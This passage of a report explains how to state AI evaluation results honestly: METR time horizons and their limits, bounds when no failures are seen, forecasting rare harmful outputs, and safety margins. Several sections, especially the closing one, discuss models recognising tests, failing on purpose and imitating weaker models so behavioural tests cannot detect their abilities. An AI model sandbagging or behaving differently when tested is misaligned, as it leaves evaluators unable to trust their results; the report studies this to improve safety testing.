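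From 4 to 8 hours, the curves are within about three points of each other. At 16 hours they differ by nine points, but the average of 31 pass-or-fail results has a standard error of about nine points, so we can barely distinguish the curves using the long tasks. Very short tasks are more useful for this. On a one-second task, curve A gives a failure rate of about 1 in 500 and curve B about 1 in 19,000, so a single failure favours curve A by a factor of about 40. One failure on a trivial question therefore helps determine the prediction for 100-hour projects, which no one has tested.

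An error in METR's code pushed the estimates in the same direction. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a regularisation term, a penalty on large values of β, that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. The error did little harm as long as there were tasks on both sides of the horizon to constrain the curve.

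The drop to about seven hours without public tasks is due to very few results. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. On four of those five, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop is mostly chance, because Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems and the suite happens to include a few long ones. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%.

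Noise in the human times also matters more for the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks that look longest will have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated that trend back to zero noise. This extrapolation is rough, since doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

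All the values in the table lie inside the published interval, but the single figure of 12 hours was less reliable. When METR tested how well each formula predicted results on task families left out of the fit, the version with one β for all models did best, and it gave a horizon about 30% lower.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. This limit applies to any model measured with the suite. It is well below the length of the longest task, which makes sense because estimating a horizon requires failures on both sides of the 50% point.

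Other testers have run into the same limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answers without first writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had reached that level on four. To get a usable curve, the researchers added ten fictional benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would score zero on each. They disclosed this, called the result a rough estimate and tried other assumptions. Even so, the upper part of the curve depends largely on their assumption that the model fails long tasks.

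### Did harder tasks confirm the estimates?

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

These figures allow a rough check on the estimate for Opus 4.6, which in March had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured. The nine months from February to November contain 2.5 doublings, a factor of 5.7. Counting back from 27 hours puts the leading model of February at about 4.8 hours, and counting forward from 12 hours would put the leading model of November at 68 hours. On this evidence, the new tasks fit the lower values in the table, from about five to seven hours, better than the 12-hour figure.

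The check has weaknesses. The new tasks may be harder for AI than the old ones of the same length, and a single model can be well ahead of the trend. The 27-hour estimate must also have a wide margin of error. Running Opus 4.6 on both sets of tasks would give a direct comparison.

But in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written early in 2026, a METR researcher noted that agents had done better than their measured horizons suggested on jobs that would take people weeks or months, building a web browser and a C compiler. The researcher no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and doubted that METR could write software tasks hard enough to measure their true horizons by then. METR did write harder tasks, and 27 hours is slightly above 24. Isolated successes on very long jobs are not conclusive, because even curve B gives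 a 6% chance of success on a month-long task, and people hear more about successes than failures.

### Why growth rates are steadier than horizons

If every human time in the suite were double its true value, every horizon would be too. On a logarithmic scale, the whole trend line would move up by one doubling and its slope would stay the same. Only an error that grows with task length, or affects newer models more than older ones, can change the doubling time.

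*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. It dropped METR's assumption that human times are known exactly and included their uncertainty in the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

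Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish the task. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The correction for failed attempts is about as large as the one for noise in Opus 4.6's horizon and goes in the opposite direction, so applying both might bring the estimate most of the way back to 12 hours.

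The reanalysis could not test whether stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, METR would have understated the length of hard tasks more than that of easy tasks, and the true growth would be faster. METR has a similar worry about its longest tasks, where most times are estimated rather than measured.

An error of this kind changes the estimated doubling time more over a short period. Across 13 doublings, roughly the span from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, an overestimate of one doubling at the top changes the doubling time by about 8%. Fewer than five doublings separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour in early 2025 from the 27 hours of November 2026, about 20 months later. If the true figure in November were 13.5 hours, the doubling time over that period would be 5.3 months instead of 4.2.

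The choice of tasks and starting date also has a larger effect than the human times. METR compared its old and new suites:

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly changes, partly because both columns use the old results for the three earliest models. In the middle row, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new suite, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Anyone quoting a doubling time should therefore give the period and the suite. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is about 110 days, between the last two figures in the right-hand column.

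### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Forecasts extend these trends over calendar time. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026 implied a ceiling of about five hours. Models have since reached several times that ceiling, if the November estimates are even roughly right.

METR rejects S-curves in general, on the grounds that it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. It adds that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. A little algebra shows how little the data reveal. Let e be the horizon on the exponential that an S-curve follows at first, and K the ceiling. The S-curve is then

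horizon = e/(1 + e/K).

An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours gives 9.1 hours when the exponential gives 10, and 33 when the exponential gives 50. The S-curve is lower by a factor of two, the usual error on a single model's horizon, only when the exponential reaches 100 hours. If the ceiling were 200 hours, a model measured at 27 hours would be only 13% below the exponential.

This is a good reason not to believe in any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none. The same lack of information limits confidence that an exponential trend will continue for years. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes this case.

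Growth could also speed up. In its note on limitations, METR thinks there is a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. But it warns that there is little data on how much faster. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI progress, changing this one assumption moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

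Even two exponential forecasts soon diverge. Going from a horizon of 27 hours to 167, a working month, takes 2.6 doublings. Models would get there in September 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or around the end of May 2028 at the older rate of seven months. Both dates also assume that month-long tasks will be the same kind of task as those in METR's suite. METR notes that all its tasks are self-contained, while most month-long projects involve other people. An agent's horizon on such projects would depend on how much help it received from a manager, and no task in the suite could measure this.

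### Objections to the tasks and the human times

Some critics think the tests had too few long tasks even before they became saturated. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original data had only six samples between two and four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed them all. A company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. METR accepts that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours had become a problem, and says it had put quality before quantity. Most of the tasks are private, which makes it hard to train on them directly but doesn't prevent training on similar ones. The effect of the RE-Bench tasks on Opus 4.6's result shows that the objection still applied to the larger suite.

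In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR's original paper lists many of the differences between its tasks and real work: a program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when automatic tests score it. METR says the people it hires are professionals with about five years' experience on average. They don't know the codebase, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

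Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. A biased sample of people would shift all the horizons but leave most of the growth in place, and METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields. The objection is still a reason not to read a horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over. In one of those fields, using software by looking at a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

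In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Naam finds that the task lengths predicted from a general index of AI capability, at the same success rate, are 33 and 41 times as long.

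Part of the gap comes from how the tasks were timed. Naam says an expert in a field may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a gap of about a factor of three at OpenAI. The comparison also rests on an extrapolated benchmark score. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

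OpenAI's own figures suggest that growth, too, depends on the success rate. The October success rates quoted at the start of the report, 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on those of four to eight, were up from an estimated 23% and 13% in March. METR's formula, applied to the middle of each band, turns these into horizons:

| Internal tasks at OpenAI | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
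| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which agrees with Naam's finding that it grew far more slowly than forecasts had predicted. But the 80% values are extrapolated from longer tasks, and two bands are too few to check whether the curve has the right shape. The kind of work affected success more than its length did. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

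Estimates of the 80% horizon also differ on METR's tasks. METR's alternative curves raise it by up to a factor of two, while *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts it at about a tenth of the published value. That paper accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and finds that the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. It also finds that this correction delays forecast dates by at most about a year, because all models' horizons fall together. These differences therefore matter more for deciding which jobs to delegate than for forecasting.

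METR's main response has been to broaden its tests. In November, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that are hard to score and reported that models were improving on them too. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

### When to report an estimate, a lower bound or neither

A tester can choose the wording by comparing the interval with the longest tasks in the suite.

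The tester can report the estimate with its interval if the whole interval lies within the range of the tasks and other reasonable curves give results inside that interval. Opus 4.5 meets these conditions on the 228-task suite, with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes and an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. That interval is still too wide to support claims that one model is slightly ahead of another. METR said of an earlier estimate for this model that it didn't know whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both are tested on the same tasks and their estimates share many of the same errors.

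If the upper end lies beyond the longest task, the data support only the lower end. For Opus 4.6, a careful statement would have been "at least about 5 hours," with a note that the standard fit gives 12 hours, other reasonable analyses give 5 to 9, and the suite has too few long tasks to set an upper limit.

If the agent still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% only where there are no data. The tester should then write "beyond this test" and report the raw results, for example "solved 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more". Readers can compare that count with the next model's, and it doesn't depend on which curve fits best. The tester may still be able to give an 80% horizon within the tested range, but estimating it requires a more flexible curve than METR's. Nguyen and Fithian found that their flexible curve predicted held-out results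 better than the straight-line version. They recommend publishing diagnostic plots beside every horizon, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks.

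## Reporting failures too rare to appear in a test

A safety test without failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, just as a capability test in which a model passes nearly every task gives only a lower bound on its ability. Even if the upper bound is low, a model that answers billions of requests could still fail many times.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and testers draw n requests independently from the same distribution as those in real use. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

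(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of such tests would include at least one failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for samples of more than 30, addressing surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or complications.

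If testers see no failures in 1,000 tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3 million failures in a billion similar requests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 tests aren't enough to show that. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure.

The invented summariser described earlier dropped the word "not" from one contract in 5,000, or about two of the 10,000 contracts it handled each day. If a test of 200 texts found no such errors, the company could truthfully report an error rate below 1.5%, which would allow up to 150 errors a day, but it would be false to claim "no errors of this kind".

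If n tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. At 95% confidence, the bound rises to 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up several bounds is more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests for each of ten kinds of failure and sees none. The ten bounds add up to 3%. But the chance of ten clean sets is about e^(−1000s), where s is the sum of the ten failure rates, so s is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. Listing the ten bounds separately and implying 95% confidence in the whole list overstates the confidence. For all ten to hold together with 95% confidence, each bound has to be 5.3/n.

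### When the bound doesn't hold

The rule assumes that the test and real use draw from the same distribution. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers left out, and the model fails on half of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, or 5 million failures in a billion requests, however many tests it passes on the other 99%. The same problem arises if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

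The tests also have to be independent. If testers sample ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and failures depend entirely on the prompt, the 1,000 answers count as only 100 tests, so the right bound is 3/100, or 3%.

Finally, a test can count only the failures that are detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients the researchers studied, whenever a study reports "zero events". In AI tests, another language model usually judges whether a failure occurred. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.6n), or from 0.3% to 0.5% for 1,000 tests.

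A judge's false alarms matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful and the judge catches it, but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Then about ten of every eleven flagged answers are harmless. People can usually check every flagged answer, because there are few of them. The failures that the judge missed are harder to find, because they're among all the unflagged answers.

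### Harmful answers under repeated sampling

Many safety tests take one answer per prompt. A model usually picks each word partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on one try may get a harmful answer on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no adversarial wording meant to defeat the safeguards. For each request, they took one "greedy" answer, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token, and then 10,000 random samples. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

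| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column shows pass@k with a harmful answer counted as success, and its curves also cross. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request it gave harmful answers to more. A safety ranking therefore needs to include the number of samples per request.

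With so many samples, false alarms could inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer even if every answer were safe. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms aren't the main explanation. If all of its 17.9% were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the judge would be wrongly flagging about one answer in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would account for only 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, though the judge may make more mistakes on that model's answers.

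The 74% includes every request with at least one harmful answer among its 10,000, so most answers may still have been safe. For someone who asks only once, the probability of a harmful answer matters more than the share in the table, which is more relevant to someone who can easily retry.

### Importance sampling

The probability that one sampled answer to a given query shows a given behaviour is the query's elicitation probability. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by counting takes tens of thousands of samples per query. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by importance sampling. They draw answers from a second model that is more prone to the behaviour, then give each answer a weight to correct for having made it more likely. If p(x) is the probability that the tested model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the second model does, the estimate from k answers is

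(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and a second model does so half the time. Each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the second model as under the tested model, so it gets a weight of 1/5,000. Among 500 answers from the second model, about 250 are harmful, and their weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000. If testers drew 500 answers from the tested model instead, they would see no harmful answer 95% of the time.

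In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so most outside testers can't use it on commercial models. The comparison left out queries with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, because counting gave nothing to compare with. The method's smallest estimates, some as low as five in a trillion, are therefore unchecked.

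The second model also has to be prone to the same failures as the tested one. If it almost never produces a kind of harmful answer that the tested model gives, the estimate will usually be too low. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens. They generated a billion short answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and counted how often it showed simple behaviours such as swearing, using Chinese characters or mentioning goblins. This gave accurate rates, from about one in ten to one in 100,000, for 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour. They then estimated the same rates by importance sampling from 960 answers, using second models built in various ways.

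The most accurate method was wrong by a factor of three to four on average, and several methods that needed less computation were wrong by a factor of 20 or more. When the second model was close enough to the tested one for 960 answers to suffice, the typical error was only about 7%. Otherwise the estimates were mostly too low, which is dangerous because it makes failures look rarer than they are. Building the second model for the most accurate method took about four million runs. Counting failures in that many ordinary answers would have measured even the rarest behaviour to within about 20%.

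These results are less favourable than those of Angell and colleagues, partly because the tasks differ. When Xun and colleagues adapted the earlier method, it failed on nine of the 21 tasks, and whether it worked depended more on the type of behaviour than on its rarity. Before relying on importance sampling, a tester should therefore check it against plain counting on less rare examples of the same behaviour.

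### Forecasting the worst query

Even an exact elicitation probability applies to only one query. In the experiments of Angell and colleagues, one rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. With millions of users, some will happen on the worst wording. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast how bad the worst of n queries will be from a much smaller sample of m queries:

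1. Draw m queries from the distribution expected in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can be extended without ever giving a probability above 1.
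4. Take the ten highest scores. The highest has an estimated 1/(m + 1) of all queries at or above it, the next 2/(m + 1), and so on. Call this share S.
5. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through the ten points.
6. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert it back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest of many independent values tends to follow one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the values come from. For one of these types, the Gumbel distribution, log S is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue informally that this type should fit language models, but they don't prove it.

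In an invented example, the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is one in 1,000, and the tenth highest is one in a million. If the ten scores lie on a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves −log p, where p is the highest elicitation probability.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
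| 10,000 | 3.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 18% | forecast |
| 1 million | 42% | forecast |

If the testers had taken one answer to each of their 1,000 queries, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet the line predicts that one of 100,000 such queries will get a harmful answer about 18% of the time.

The same line gives the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once:

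1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For the 100,000 queries in the example, this is about three in four. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure. If each of the 100,000 queries had an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure would still be 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes in the main test, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off.

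The comparison method fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries, not just the ten worst. It underestimated the true value in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. An overestimate may delay a release unnecessarily, but an underestimate is worse because it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence as a stand-in for harm because it takes little compute to calculate, but a model can convey the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

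No forecast extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond its sample, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending six. Jones and colleagues suggest that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

The slope is also uncertain because it is fitted to ten points. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 18%, but it would be 6% if the score actually rose a third more slowly with the number of queries, and 34% if it rose a third faster. Errors this large are common with ten points, even when the true tail is perfectly straight.

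### Why real prompts are harder to forecast

Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give an example of how a rare kind of input can distort a forecast. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the common prompts, so the forecast can be much too low even though the test sample was random.

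They tried the method on real user prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, and forecast the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the deployment set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test set. Jones and colleagues probably got better results because each of their query sets came from a single instruction to a single model, so the queries varied less than real users' prompts.

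A good fit doesn't rule out such errors. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the tail index, a number that is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavier one, in which extreme values are more common. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index of its toxicity scores by 0.28, and a standard test found nothing wrong with the fits. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The smaller sample had only 100 scores in the part of the tail used for the fit, and Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 such scores. The method of Jones and colleagues assumes that the index is zero instead of estimating it, but ten points are far too few to check that assumption.

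Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned models so that their worst scores followed the line, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks. On the toxic prompts, the median improvement was a factor of 3.3. Developers of large commercial models would still have to show that this works for failures they didn't train on.

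### Forecasts from real traffic

The deployment simulation of Williams and colleagues, described earlier, more simply uses the failure rate observed in replayed conversations as the forecast. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. Because the rates differ so widely, a correlation this high still allows sizeable errors. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for extremist content was 1.3 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 4.6, and the error for calculator hacking was larger.

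A report should compare such forecasts with a simple alternative. The assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was better mainly where behaviour had changed. It gave the closer forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

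Williams and colleagues also stated in advance the rate below which they might miss a new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With n at about 700,000 replies, the threshold was 0.003%, or about 20/n. This is nearly seven times the rule-of-three bound because an automated audit can easily overlook something that appears only once or twice. They found no new kind above the threshold, but one just below it could still appear almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

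Counting failures in a test can't measure how often the rarest ones occur. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. They add that this would not be enough if a new model's features create risks that old conversations don't bring out.

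### Wording for a zero, a small count and a forecast

A report of zero failures should give the number of tests, the source of the inputs, the bound and the way the testers looked for failures. For example:

"We found no harmful answers in 1,000 conversations drawn at random from June's traffic, with one answer each. The automatic judge caught 90% of known harmful answers in a separate check. Allowing for this, we are 95% confident that the rate in similar traffic is below 0.33%, or 3.3 million per billion conversations. We did not test deliberate misuse."

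For a small count, the raw numbers should come first, because a percentage alone can hide how few cases it rests on:

"Two of 10,000 answers were harmful (0.02%; 95% interval 0.002% to 0.07%). People confirmed that both were harmful. At this rate, a billion similar requests would produce about 200,000 harmful answers, with a plausible range of 24,000 to 720,000."

A forecast should come with its distance from the data and its main assumptions:

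"None of our 1,000 test queries had more than a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer. We extended a line through the ten highest scores and forecast that the worst of 100,000 similar queries would have about an 18% chance. Changing the line's slope by a third moves the forecast to between 6% and 34%. The forecast covers 100 times as many queries as we tested, and it could be much too low if users send kinds of queries that are missing from our sample."

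If they can, testers should hold back part of their data and report how well a forecast from the rest predicts it. If a forecast from 1,000 queries fails at 10,000, they shouldn't report it as an estimate for a million.

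## Turning test results into a stated safety margin

A score or failure rate can't settle whether a model is safe to release until someone has decided what level would be dangerous. The safety margin is the distance between that level and the measured result, after allowing for known errors. For a test in which a higher score means more dangerous ability,

margin = T − (S + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄).

T is the dangerous level and S is the measured score. The other terms allow for sampling error (a₁), weak elicitation (a₂), conditions beyond the tested range (a₃) and improvement before the next test (a₄). If the margin is zero or negative, the model may still be below the dangerous level, but the test does not support that claim.

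### From a raw gap to a margin

Suppose a company tests a new model on 400 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. The model solves 42% with a budget of 1 million tokens per task and 50% with 10 million. The company's threshold is 65%.

1. **Dangerous level.** The company starts from the harm it wants to prevent, such as an unskilled criminal breaking into a hospital's network, and asks experts what score a model capable of that would get. If their answers differ, it takes the lowest plausible one, here 65%.
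2. **Measured result.** It uses the highest score, 50%, which leaves a raw gap of 15 points.
3. **Sampling error.** The standard error of 50% on 400 tasks is 2.5 points. Only an underestimate matters here, so the company adds 1.645 standard errors, or 4.1 points, for one-sided 95% confidence.
4. **Weak elicitation.** The testers gave the model no debugger, a tool for examining a running program. On earlier models, a good one added 10 points.
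5. **Extrapolation.** The company expects serious attackers to spend 30 million tokens per task. At 8 points per tenfold increase, tripling the budget adds 8 × log₁₀ 3, or 3.8 points.
6. **Improvement before the next test.** Users of earlier models found better prompts and tools after release, worth about 2 points a month. The next test is three months away, so the company adds 6 points.

| Step | Points | Remaining margin |
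|---|---|---|
| Threshold minus measured score | 65 − 50 | 15.0 |
| Sampling error | 4.1 | 10.9 |
| Weak elicitation | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| Extrapolation to 30 million tokens | 3.8 | −2.9 |
| Improvement over three months | 6.0 | −8.9 |

The company can't claim that the model will stay below 65% until the next test. It could add safeguards as if the model had reached the threshold, or replace some of the allowances with measurements. If the model scored 52% with the debugger and 30 million tokens per task, the company would only have to subtract allowances for sampling error and later improvement, which would leave a margin of 2.9 points.

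Adding every allowance at its worst value can be too pessimistic, because independent random errors rarely all reach their worst values together. The expected gains from the debugger and the extra budget still belong in the sum, but the standard errors of independent estimates combine as the square root of the sum of squares. If the debugger's 10 points also had a standard error of 3, the combined error would be √(2.5² + 3²), or 3.9 points, instead of 5.5.

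The allowance for improvement depends on which systems the claim covers. For a released model, the allowance has to cover new tools, prompts and fine-tuning. If the claim also covers the developer's next models, the allowance has to include progress in training, which is faster. A time horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites a METR estimate that the doubling time for software engineering is 4.2 months, which gives a factor of 2.7 in half a year. At METR's later figure of 3.6 months, the factor is 3.2. If a model's horizon is a third of the dangerous level, its successor could therefore exceed that level within six months.

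### What the margin is worth in tokens

A gap in points is hard to judge without knowing what it would cost to close. If the score keeps rising by 8 points for each tenfold increase in budget, closing a gap of G points takes

10^(G/8)

times the budget. For the raw gap of 15 points this is a factor of 75, or 750 million tokens per task. With the debugger, the gap is 5 points and the factor is 4.2. One ordinary tool turns a margin that looks comfortable into one that an attacker could cross with 42 million tokens per task.

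Both factors are extrapolations from two scores. If the 8-point difference has a standard error of 2 points, the true gain per tenfold increase could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 points, which puts the factor for the raw gap between about 18 and 5,600. The score might also level off before 65%, or rise faster once the model has enough tokens to finish a kind of attack it previously had to abandon. The company should report the factor with its range, as an illustration of how much depends on the budget, and should test at 100 million tokens if it can afford to.

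### Why failure doesn't disprove an ability

If a model breaks into a test network, this shows that it can do so under those conditions, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because it may have lacked the right prompt, tool or budget, or failed on purpose.

How strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how likely the testers were to bring out the ability if the model had it. Suppose they think the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability, and that their methods would reveal it 80% of the time. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or 17%. If their methods would reveal it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 41%. If a model with the ability would recognise the test and deliberately fail, the probability stays at 50%. One genuine success would raise the probability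 to 100% in all three cases.

Testers usually blame weak elicitation for this asymmetry. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives a further limit from what the evaluator can perceive. It describes the evaluator and the model by the inputs that each can tell apart. Imagine a reviewer who can distinguish programs that run from programs that crash, but can't spot security holes. A model that can do both could ignore the holes and answer exactly as a weaker model would, and the reviewer couldn't tell. But a model can't hide its failure to make a distinction that the reviewer can make. It has to give the same answer to two programs that look the same to it, so a reviewer who tries both will see the mistake.

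A pass therefore shows that the model draws at least the distinctions that the evaluator draws, but it may draw more. Mahran proves that no behavioural test can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. So if a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) relies on behaviour alone to show that a model lacks an ability, it must assume that the model is cooperating.

Testers can respond by trying harder to elicit the capability, with more attempts, better tools and larger budgets. This helps with a model that is trying to succeed, and most of the elicitation allowance covers such cases. It doesn't help with a perfect imitator, which can keep failing however much effort the testers make.

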